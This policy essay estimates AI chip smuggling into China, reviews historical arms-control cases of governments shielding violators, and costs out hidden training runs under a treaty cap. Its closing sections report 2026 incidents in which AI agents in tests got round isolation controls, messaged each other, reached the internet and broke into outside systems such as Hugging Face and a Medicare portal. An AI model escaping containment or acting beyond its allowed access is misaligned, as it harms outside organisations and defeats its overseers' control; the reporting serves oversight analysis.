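The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but relented in July. In January 2026 it issued a rule governing sales to China of the more powerful H200. The gap between what Chinese buyers want and what they can lawfully import has therefore changed several times, and so has the incentive to smuggle.

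In the newest estimate, published in April 2026, Epoch AI put the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch estimated the scale of chip smuggling from both the exporting and the receiving end. For the exporting end, it added up every diversion that prosecutors or journalists had alleged, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that known cases make up between 10 and 80 per cent of the total and most likely about a quarter. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

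For the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and used wider ranges for 2025. It then added an allowance for buyers who had arranged their own imports, which produced a median of about 700,000 chips.

The two results are close but not fully independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and Epoch took much of the resale method from CNAS (2025), an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That study estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on the same study to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

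Epoch's result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch chose its central value for that share partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer, account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power on its list, and the Megaspeed figure is based on press reports.

The low end of the range is easier to defend than the middle. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025. At Epoch's conversion rate, that is nearly 30,000 H100-equivalents. A total of several hundred thousand over two years is plausible if there were a few more operations of that size.

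These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice American rules generally permit. Smuggling also continued after the period the estimates cover. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the nonprofit C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks, analysed Chinese procurement contracts up to mid-January 2026 and concluded that China was still obtaining restricted chips through illicit channels and opaque networks of vendors.

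### The American prosecutions

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men over the Super Micro servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers at the men's direction and falsely claimed to be the end user. It then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

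Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say inspectors saw non-working replicas and the real machines had already gone to China. Before a visit by Commerce Department inspectors that December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

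Super Micro is not a defendant, and according to the charges its compliance staff were also deceived. Governments have trouble seeing what firms do, and Super Micro apparently had the same trouble with its executives. But one of the accused sat on its board, so if the charges are true, it is hard to say whether the company was a victim or a violator. An AI laboratory's compliance officer could similarly be deceived and give a government an honest but false assurance.

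Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, entered the other large guilty plea, in Houston. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that they falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in the same investigation, and allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

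More charges followed in 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) concerns Greg Lui, whom the FBI accuses of selling to the Chinese government itself. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the arrest of three people in March over false certificates for a large order of servers. In August 2025, the Department of Justice had announced an earlier case involving two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles.

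| Case | Amount | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted to China | Sun pleaded guilty, with sentencing due in September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; Chang is at large |
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan | No separate total | Charged in late 2025 |
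| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips exported; two later shipments stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Los Angeles pair | Tens of millions of dollars | Charged in August 2025 |
| Order for 750 servers | About $170 million | Three people arrested in March 2026 |
| Lui | More than $300 million | Charged in October 2026 |

Some of these charges may fail. EconoTimes reviewed five American cases and reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of them. Other countries have begun to prosecute too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

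Courts have sentenced few AI chip smugglers so far. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced one man to a year and a day. If a quarter of smugglers were caught and each received that sentence, smugglers would serve about three months on average. The export control law allows up to 20 years in prison, so judges could make the deterrent much stronger, and they may do so in larger cases.

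Established companies have more to lose. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's penalties and forfeitures for illegal transfers of chip technology to China had come to nearly $420 million over twelve months. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of this. It had sent $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, so the penalty was twice the value of the goods. If a company made a 30 per cent profit on such sales, the expected fine would exceed the profit if the chance of having to pay it were above 15 per cent. But a fine like that would do little to deter the owners of a front company, who can abandon it and register another.

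On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except where the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This should make the usual third-country routes harder to use, but the exception may be a weak point. Ten days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. How well the rule works will depend largely on whether officials check who owns a buyer or only where it is based.

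### Would a treaty have the same problem?

The proportion of chips that escape American export controls is a poor guide to the proportion that would escape an AI treaty. The controls are one country's rules, and the Chinese government rejects them. Reselling the chips is legal in China, and in 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors offering them online. A smuggler has to deceive American officials only until the chips cross the border. After that, the buyer can openly install them in an ordinary data centre, hire staff and pay the electricity bill.

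Libya was in much the same position. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in 1993, so no treaty barred Libya from building the plant, and it had good reason to help Imhausen conceal it. In both cases the seller's government opposed the trade, at least officially, but the buyer's government wanted it.

A treaty would oblige both governments to look for violators. The Chinese police and tax authorities could trace resellers far more easily than American investigators can, unless the Chinese government chose to protect them. Violators would also have to hide for much longer than smugglers do, because a forbidden cluster must stay secret from neighbours, power companies and its own technicians for as long as it runs. For these reasons, current smuggling rates probably overstate evasion under a treaty, although nobody can calculate by how much.

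But scarcity can make smuggling profitable. Epoch says that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. At one and a half times, a smuggler who pays $100,000 for a server gains $50,000 if it gets through and loses $100,000 if customs officers seize it. Ignoring other costs and the risk of prison, smuggling is profitable on average if officers seize fewer than one in three servers. At double the price, it is profitable if they seize fewer than half.

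The price of smuggled servers in China is held down today because buyers can also use domestic chips, lawful imports or rented computing abroad. Someone who wanted to train a banned model under a treaty would have no lawful alternative. If such a buyer paid ten times the manufacturer's price, smuggling would remain profitable until officers seized nine in ten servers.

Smuggling has persisted even where a treaty bound both the importing and exporting countries. In the 1990s traders smuggled ozone-depleting refrigerants into the United States, although it and the main supplying countries had joined the Montreal Protocol. The phase-out and taxes had raised the American price, while factories in developing countries could still legally produce the chemicals for some years. An AI treaty would create a similar opportunity for smugglers if it set different limits for different countries or left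 out a chip-producing country.

Still, even at a higher price, the black market would have fewer, more determined customers. Many of today's buyers want chips for ordinary commercial or academic work, and most of them would probably not risk prison for a secret cluster if they could do that work lawfully in a monitored one. A treaty that banned large training runs would also reduce demand for many existing chips. Chips themselves might become cheap, but a large cluster hidden from inspectors would be valuable.

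For a treaty, the size of the largest hidden cluster would therefore matter more than the percentage of chips that escape controls. Suppose treaty enforcement were a hundred times as effective as American export controls have been, so that smugglers moved 6,600 H100-equivalents instead of 660,000. These would do little harm if they were scattered among hundreds of owners, but together in one building they would amount to about 400 times the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft allows an owner to keep undeclared.

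Chips already smuggled into China would also complicate the first inventory, because American sales records would show many of them in Malaysia or Singapore, or with companies that no longer exist. Only the Chinese government could readily find them, and it would do best to count them early. Their present owners broke no Chinese law by buying them, so they would have little to fear from registering them. After the deadline, unregistered chips would be illegal, and their owners would have a reason not to report them.

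## Governments that tolerate or shield the violator

West Germany was slow to act on the warnings it received about Rabta, but it eventually prosecuted the head of Imhausen-Chemie. Other governments have learned of violations they had not ordered and let them continue, or have protected the violator after foreigners exposed him.

### Why protect someone who broke the rules?

A government may gain from the violation. A minister who would never have approved a secret tank programme can still be glad that the country has one, especially if a neighbour is hostile. The government may also want to avoid the embarrassment of a public trial.

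Some violators are too useful or too powerful to punish. Jailing the head of a country's only centrifuge team, for example, would set back the team's lawful work too. An army can obstruct an investigation or help bring down the cabinet that ordered it. The violator may also know which officials ignored the violation, and a trial would give him a reason to name them.

A government that benefits from a violation wants it to continue, but one that is only embarrassed by it usually wants to end it quietly, and may shut the programme down while protecting the person who ran it. Foreign governments can sometimes accept this, since they mainly need the violation to end.

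### Weimar Germany and its army

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft or a general staff. Germany signed because it had little choice, and most Germans thought the terms unjust. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, describe how the army evaded the terms from the start. General Hans von Seeckt kept the general staff going under the name "Troops Office". Starting in 1925, designers at the arms firm Krupp worked under a false name to develop a family of tanks, which they called tractors. Almost a thousand German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union.

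Seeckt reportedly also tried to hide the breaches from the civilian government, and it is unclear from the records how much ministers knew in the republic's first years. But Koch and colleagues find strong evidence that Gustav Stresemann, briefly chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister for six years, knew of many of the violations and approved of them. He nevertheless told the Reichstag, the German parliament, in 1925 that Germany had disarmed. According to Time, he called reports to the contrary "ridiculous inventions".

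By the mid-1920s, the rearmament had probably moved from "not known" to "tolerated" on the scale of approval. The breaches that Stresemann actively approved were no longer unsanctioned, even though the army had thought of them.

Carl Severing, a Social Democrat, is a more revealing example because he disliked what the army was doing. *Secret German Army*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, describes him telling a Reichstag committee about an illegal force that Germany began raising in 1922–23. In 1928 he became interior minister in a new government and insisted on knowing about the army's hidden budgets. At a cabinet meeting on 18 October, the heads of the army and navy told ministers about their breaches of the treaty. Severing recalled the meeting in his 1946 testimony to the Nuremberg tribunal, which Harvard Law School has published. He thought the hidden spending was between 5.5 and 6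 million marks, which he considered trifling. The officers promised to commit no more violations, and Severing accepted "a certain political responsibility" for the ones they had disclosed.

Severing was testifying for Erich Raeder, the former head of the navy, whose lawyer wanted to show that Raeder had not acted without the government's knowledge. The testimony helped Raeder by shifting some of the blame to the government, but it also implicated Severing himself, which makes it easier to believe. His claim that the navy committed no further breaches while he was minister is less reliable. Koch and colleagues report that in 1929 Germany began to build three battleships that would exceed the treaty's tonnage limit, though Severing may not have known how large they would be.

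The government had several reasons to tolerate the army. Even Severing thought that the treaty left eastern Germany exposed to attack from Poland, and he recalled agreeing that weapons found in East Prussia should go to the people who lived there. The government was also weak. Koch and colleagues doubt that it could have controlled the country's large paramilitary groups, let alone abolished them as the treaty required. Much of the public also sided with the army.

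The Allies knew a good deal about Germany's violations. Their inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time, but a German liaison committee, first led by a general who opposed the treaty, usually revealed surprise visits in advance. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt the general staff, was training volunteers and held too many weapons. Britain and France had hinted that they would withdraw troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory, but the troops stayed at first.

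Germany then proposed a security treaty, which became the Locarno Pact of October 1925. The Allied troops left the northern Rhineland in January 1926 and the inspectors left Germany a year later, with most of the violations unresolved. German Social Democrats revealed more of the secret work in December 1926, but this had no effect. The League of Nations took over responsibility for investigating violations but, according to Koch and colleagues, did nothing.

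The Allies had their own inspectors' report and did not believe Stresemann's denials. They stopped pressing Germany because they were tired of enforcement and hoped that Locarno had made it unnecessary. Many people in Britain had also come to think the Treaty of Versailles was too harsh, and the British government seemed to worry more about the Soviet Union, German communists and a dominant France than about the German army.

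German weapons research sped up after the inspectors left, and Krupp moved its secret design bureau back to its main works in Essen. Germany had complied more earlier, when Britain and France acted together and threatened to occupy its territory. It reportedly cut its army to the legal size after a threat to occupy the Ruhr in 1922. The timing suggests that leniency made the violations worse. But leniency can't explain everything that followed, because Hitler's government expanded the secret programme far beyond what Weimar ministers had tolerated and then openly renounced the limits in 1935.

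### The ring magnets

Between late 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to the Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Such magnets go into the bearing at the top of a gas centrifuge's spinning cylinder. Kan (2005), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, identifies the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. The order was worth about $70,000. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and the Pakistani laboratory was not under international safeguards.

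The sale became public in February 1996, when the *Washington Times* reported on American intelligence about it. American law required sanctions if China had "willfully" helped Pakistan's programme, so the Clinton administration had to decide what the Chinese government had known. The main sanction would have stopped the US Export-Import Bank from financing American companies' business in China. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, estimated that $10 billion to $20 billion in loans was at stake. Even the lower figure is more than 140,000 times the price of the magnets. American exporters such as Boeing would have borne part of the cost.

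American officials disagreed about the evidence. Kan cites press reports that the CIA's director, John Deutch, thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and that the defence secretary agreed. Officials responsible for trade and finance replied that there was no solid proof. The Chinese negotiators would neither confirm nor deny the sale. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, they said any such deal would have been a routine transaction of little interest to top officials.

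On 10 May 1996 the administration announced it would not impose sanctions. China promised the next day not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), a reporter asked how Beijing's claim of ignorance could be credible in such a tightly controlled society. McCurry, the president's spokesman, answered that Chinese companies now had considerable autonomy and that central authorities might not normally regulate a sale of that size. He added that the magnets were not on the international list of controlled nuclear exports, and that the United States had no information contradicting the Chinese account.

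The fullest discussion of the denial is in an April 1997 hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997). Robert Einhorn, a State Department official who worked on the case, said it was credible that senior leaders had not known in advance, and that this seemed more plausible the more he learned about China's rudimentary export controls. He first said the administration had concluded that the Chinese government did not wilfully help Pakistan. When Senator Carl Levin questioned him, he corrected himself and said the administration had been unable to determine this either way. The United States had therefore applied a rule under which China would escape sanctions unless somebody could prove what its leaders knew.

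Gary Milhollin, a law professor who tracked nuclear exports, told the same hearing that the magnets were made specifically for centrifuges. An arm of the Chinese government had sold them directly to a secret weapons facility, and he thought this violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The *Los Angeles Times* described such magnets as fairly simple items also used in stereos and windscreen wipers, but Einhorn called the ones in the order "custom-built" in his written statement.

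Both descriptions can be right. The low price makes it believable that no minister saw the order, but the custom design and the identity of the buyer make it very unlikely that everyone at the company was ignorant. Deutch's view also fits the official finding, which concerned only the central authorities, because an official in the middle of the nuclear bureaucracy could have approved the sale without telling the leadership.

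China's record gave other governments reason to doubt Beijing. The National Security Archive (2004), which publishes declassified documents, shows that Chinese diplomats would not give a clear answer in 1982 about nuclear help to Pakistan. State Department analysts concluded in 1983 that China was providing such help, and Chinese diplomats denied reports of it in 1989. But the Archive also suggests that Beijing may really have lost control in the case of the magnets, as the Chinese economy grew more complex.

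The sale is hard to place on the scale. "Forbidden" does not fit, because Chinese policy had long favoured Pakistan's programme and an export manager could reasonably have thought the leadership would approve. "Not known" fits Beijing's account. Einhorn made the best argument for "deliberately not known" when he told the senators that failing to set up effective export controls for long enough would become "a conscious act of neglect". A government can avoid learning about individual sales by never creating an office that must approve them.

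China told the United States that it had removed the official responsible for the company from his post and penalized him. Einhorn did not know what the penalty was, but he thought China had acted because the publicity embarrassed it. Embarrassment can therefore lead a government to discipline a violator as well as to shield one.

In October 1996 the American press reported a CIA finding that the same company had sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment for nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The CIA reportedly thought the sale had probably needed approval from senior officials, and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the destination. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its May promise, but did not publicly say whether the transfers came before or after the promise.

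Congress had already extended the Export-Import Bank sanctions to "persons" in September 1996, which made it easier to punish a company without proving what its government knew. Later administrations mostly took this approach. Kan counts 14 occasions by October 2005 on which the George W. Bush administration sanctioned Chinese entities but not the Chinese government.

### A. Q. Khan's pardon

The laboratory that bought the magnets was named after Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had brought centrifuge technology to Pakistan from Europe in the 1970s. Khan's network sold enrichment equipment or designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Kan cites reports that Libya also received a nuclear bomb design that China had given Pakistan in the early 1980s.

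Foreign governments suspected Khan well before they exposed him. A *Washington Post* investigation, summarized in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found that in 2001 the United States began pressing President Pervez Musharraf to remove Khan from the nuclear establishment. Musharraf moved him out of the laboratory that year but let him keep his freedom and an honorary title. A Pakistani diplomat later said that Chinese officials had complained in 2002 that Khan was in China bribing people.

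In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear programme and handed over its records. Pakistan could then no longer deny that the sales had taken place, only that the state had made them. On 4 February 2004 Khan took full responsibility on television and said that the government had never authorized his activities. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest until 2009 but did not let American or IAEA investigators question him directly.

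Musharraf had nearly every motive to shield Khan. Many Pakistanis regarded Khan as the father of the country's bomb, so a trial would have turned the public, and perhaps part of the army, against Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup. Khan could also have testified about which generals had known what he was doing, and named people and suppliers that Pakistan's own nuclear programme still relied on.

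The right grade probably differs by customer. Pakistan bought missile technology from North Korea in the 1990s, so the state had something to gain from Khan's dealings with that country, and flying centrifuges there would have been difficult without the armed forces' help. In 2008 Khan told journalists that the army had supervised such a shipment in 2000, which Pakistani officials denied. His word is weak evidence, because by then he had spent four years under house arrest and had good reason to shift the blame. Even so, "tolerated" is more plausible than "not known" for North Korea. The Libyan sales look more like private business. Khan's superiors may not have known about them, though his wealth and constant travel gave them ample reason to ask.

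The United States accepted the pardon because it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and in June 2004 it made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. But Bush privately told Vladimir Putin in 2005 that Musharraf was either getting nothing out of Khan or not being forthcoming, according to declassified records described by Firstpost.

The pardon did not keep the network going. As far as is publicly known, Khan made no further sales, and Pakistan passed a stricter export control law in 2004. The pardon's main harm was that investigators lost information. They needed to find out who else had bought the bomb design, which would have fitted on a few computer disks. Khan was best placed to tell them, but he was in a house in Islamabad that they could not enter. Kan notes that they did not know whether Iran or North Korea had received the design.

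### Karl Lee

Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman who also called himself Karl Lee, is the clearest example of a trader whom foreign governments had publicly identified but could not reach. The US Treasury sanctioned his company, LIMMT, in 2006 for supplying Iran's missile programme. That December the UN Security Council, with China voting in favour, ordered all countries to stop such supplies. Li's trade therefore concerned China's international obligations as well as American law.

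The Manhattan district attorney charged Li in 2009 with using false company names to move money through New York banks. In an indictment made public in April 2014, federal prosecutors alleged that since 2006 he had made about 165 transactions in US dollars, worth more than $8.5 million in total, through a network of front companies. The US government seized nearly $7 million from accounts linked to him and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to the United States using its own laws to punish Chinese companies and individuals.

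China's refusal to hand Li over is weak evidence by itself that it was protecting him, because China and the United States have no extradition treaty and many governments refuse to extradite their own citizens. But China could have prosecuted him at home under the missile export rules it had published in 2002, and no such trial was publicly known when the United States charged him in 2014.

Beijing could not plausibly have claimed ignorance of Li's trade, the excuse that worked for the ring magnets. The United States named him publicly in 2006, and diplomats repeatedly raised his business with Beijing after that. A central official might easily have missed any single transaction, because his dollar transactions averaged only about $52,000, less than the magnet order, and not all were for missile parts. His trade may have begun as "not known", but "tolerated" is the most natural reading of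 the later years. A slightly kinder reading is that central officials asked the local authorities to stop him and did not check whether they had.

It is less clear why China would have protected a metals trader than why Pakistan protected Khan, because China hardly depended on the trader. It may have valued its relations with Iran, or not wanted to appear to be enforcing American sanctions. The second motive could also matter under an AI treaty, since a government might be willing to punish one of its laboratories on its own initiative, but not after a rival had publicly accused the laboratory and demanded an arrest.

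### Does accepting a denial pay?

China's nuclear exports after May 1996 are the best evidence that it can. Einhorn testified in April 1997 that the United States had no basis to conclude that China had broken its May 1996 promise. China issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and joined an international committee on nuclear trade the following month. It also promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

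An episode in early 1998 tested that promise. Kan reports that the company that sold the magnets was negotiating to supply an Iranian nuclear centre with hundreds of tons of a chemical used in processing uranium, using false documents about the buyer. The United States protested, and Beijing stopped the sale. The company had apparently not reformed, but its government now intervened when told of a violation.

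The denial probably made the 1996 agreement easier to reach, because China could promise to stop without confessing. But the United States had also put pressure on China by approving no Export-Import Bank loans to it for about three months, and Einhorn thought the threat of sanctions had helped. China also wanted American nuclear technology, which it could not buy until the president certified that China was not helping other countries get the bomb. Clinton certified this in January 1998. China's behaviour might have improved just as much if the United States had rejected the denial and kept the same pressure.

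There is also evidence on the other side. American intelligence named China as the principal supplier of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after the promise, and could not rule out continuing contacts as late as 2003. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told her Chinese counterpart in April 1997 that there had been little progress on chemical and missile exports, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Readout on Albright/Qian Meeting* (1997). A table printed with the U.S. Senate hearing lists ten reported Chinese transfers since 1992, only one of which had led to sanctions. A speaker quoted in the House International Relations Committee's *U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* argued that "silence is consent" and that letting the magnet sale pass would lead to more such deals.

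Punishment did not work much better. The United States imposed sanctions over missile exports to Pakistan in 1991 and again in 1993. Each time it lifted them in return for a promise, and the exports continued in some form. Milhollin blamed this on lifting them too soon. Einhorn thought a threat often worked better than a sanction, because a country already under sanctions has less reason to hold back. Two rounds of sanctions against one country are too few to show whether Milhollin or Einhorn was right.

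It is also difficult to show that accepting denials led to more of them. China had been denying nuclear help to Pakistan since the 1980s, long before the magnet decision. After that decision, American officials increasingly spoke of Chinese "entities" acting by themselves. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2004 that "in some cases" these companies were involved in foreign nuclear and missile programmes without their government's knowledge. This wording allowed Washington to punish a company without confronting Beijing, which did not have to explain the remaining cases.

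The accepting side's next steps seem to have mattered more than whether it believed the denial. After 1996 the United States kept watching Chinese nuclear exports and still had something that China wanted. In Germany the Allies first gave up part of their occupation, which left them with less to threaten, and then withdrew the inspectors, which made them less likely to notice new violations. The German army also probably wanted to rearm much more than the Chinese leadership wanted to sell magnets at $14 each, which could explain much of the difference.

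Foreign investigators did not get to question the person responsible in either the magnet case or Khan's. A government that did not know about a violation has a lot to learn from that person and comparatively little to hide, so other countries can reasonably demand access in return for accepting its denial. Under an AI treaty, they might agree not to punish a government for a laboratory's secret training run, or even accept a pardon for the laboratory's director, if inspectors could interview the director and the engineers. The inspectors would need to ask where every copy of the model had gone, because shutting down the laboratory would not recover a copy already sent abroad.

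## How AI companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies could break limits on their own

Cost is the first factor in whether a company or an army unit could train a forbidden model without its government noticing. A junior manager can sign off on a cheap run that needs a few engineers, but somebody senior has to approve the money, buildings and electricity for an expensive one.

### The cost of a forbidden run

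The general cap in the MIRI draft is 10²⁴ operations per run. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take a single chip about 694,000 hours. A thousand chips would finish it in 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $1.4 million.

Two dollars an hour is now a little low for an H100. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average rent of $2.82 an hour, down from $6.62 in late 2023. At $2.82, the run would cost about $2 million. The newer B200 rented for $3.68 an hour in April 2026 but is more than twice as fast, so a thousand of them would finish in about 13 days for $1.1 million. Rents kept changing during 2026, as Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), but even if they doubled, the run would cost only about $4 million on H100s.

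Cost rises in proportion to the size of the run. The table uses H100s at $2.82 an hour.

| Operations | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Rent | Yearly budget of which the rent is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| 10²³ | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | $2 million | $200 million |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | $200 million | $20 billion |

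The last column assumes that leaders tend to overlook unexplained spending of up to 1 per cent of an organisation's budget, which is a guess. On that assumption, a run of 10²⁶ could go unnoticed only in an organisation that spends at least $20 billion a year, such as a large technology company or a major country's armed forces. For a run of 10²⁴ the threshold is $200 million, and thousands of ordinary companies, universities and military research centres spend that much. For a run of 10²², a firm with a dozen employees would be large enough. A lower cap therefore increases the number of organisations that could break it without their leaders noticing, though most of them have no wish to train a forbidden model and nobody who knows how.

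A treaty can't avoid this by setting a permanent cap of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years, a run of 10²⁴ would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today.

### AI companies

A leading AI company would find a run of 10²⁴ FLOP easiest to hide because it already has the chips, so it would not have to buy or rent anything, and its electricity bill would hardly change. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company with one million of them could complete the run in 42 minutes using all of them, or in 29 days using one in a thousand.

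A training run that exceeds the treaty's cap would need a few engineers and whoever allocates time on the cluster. The chief executive would not have to know, so the government could be two steps removed from the decision. The team might want a research result or a better product, and the company would gain a lead over competitors that kept to the cap.

The public might not learn of the model either. In 2026, OpenAI trained a research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but never meant for release. It became publicly known because of a security incident. Nolan (2026) explains in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that American developers can voluntarily submit models to the government for up to 30 days before release. A model that a company keeps for its own use has no release date, and Nolan notes that critics have called such internal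 use a blind spot in many proposals for governing AI.

A company can break a training rule it supports. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic endorses a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing AI development across the industry, and also describes breaking one of its own rules. The company tries not to train models on their written reasoning, because this might teach them to hide what they are doing. In spring 2026 it discovered that a fraction of its runs had trained models on their reasoning, and traced the cause to several misconfigurations in its software.

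Anthropic then froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. An accidental breach of a compute cap is less likely, because a company can count operations more easily than it can check what thousands of training tasks contain. But while nobody at Anthropic had anything to gain from these errors, a team that wanted to exceed a cap could exploit the same confusion.

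Smaller companies would have to rent chips. SemiAnalysis lists H100s as sold out for immediate rental from February to April 2026, which would have delayed a violator in a hurry. But some chips are available less formally, from companies with spare servers. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers describe startups that had committed to more servers than they could use. A subtenant could train a model on chips listed by inspectors under another company's name, and that company might never ask what the subtenant was training.

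### AI agents that acted without approval

Several companies learned in 2026 that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, had entered other organisations' computer systems without anyone's approval. These incidents are the best recent evidence of how quickly leaders find out what is happening on their companies' computers, although they did not break any limit on training.

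The most serious case happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training and security tests got round the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages and reached the internet. One team saw signs of this in late May. On 5 July other staff began responding to an outage that the agents had caused, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message exchange or understand its importance. The staff's repairs accidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

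Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the threat was long over by then and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI already had monitoring software that it estimates would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied the software to these tests.

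OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three, the earliest from April. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The transcripts had been available for up to three months before the review, much as the CIA's saxitoxin had sat in a freezer that nobody inventoried. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a larger review later found four cases, all in tests built by Irregular.

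Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models in August, and Nolan reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular was again the cause. A mistake by one contractor can therefore produce incidents at several companies at about the same time.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, had similar trouble. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but its researchers still did not fully understand why the models left the test environment. Despite its technical expertise and public mandate, the institute did not prevent actions that no minister had approved.

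### How the news reached Canberra

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to trace how one incident reached the government. On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare about a "security vulnerability", using an inbox meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

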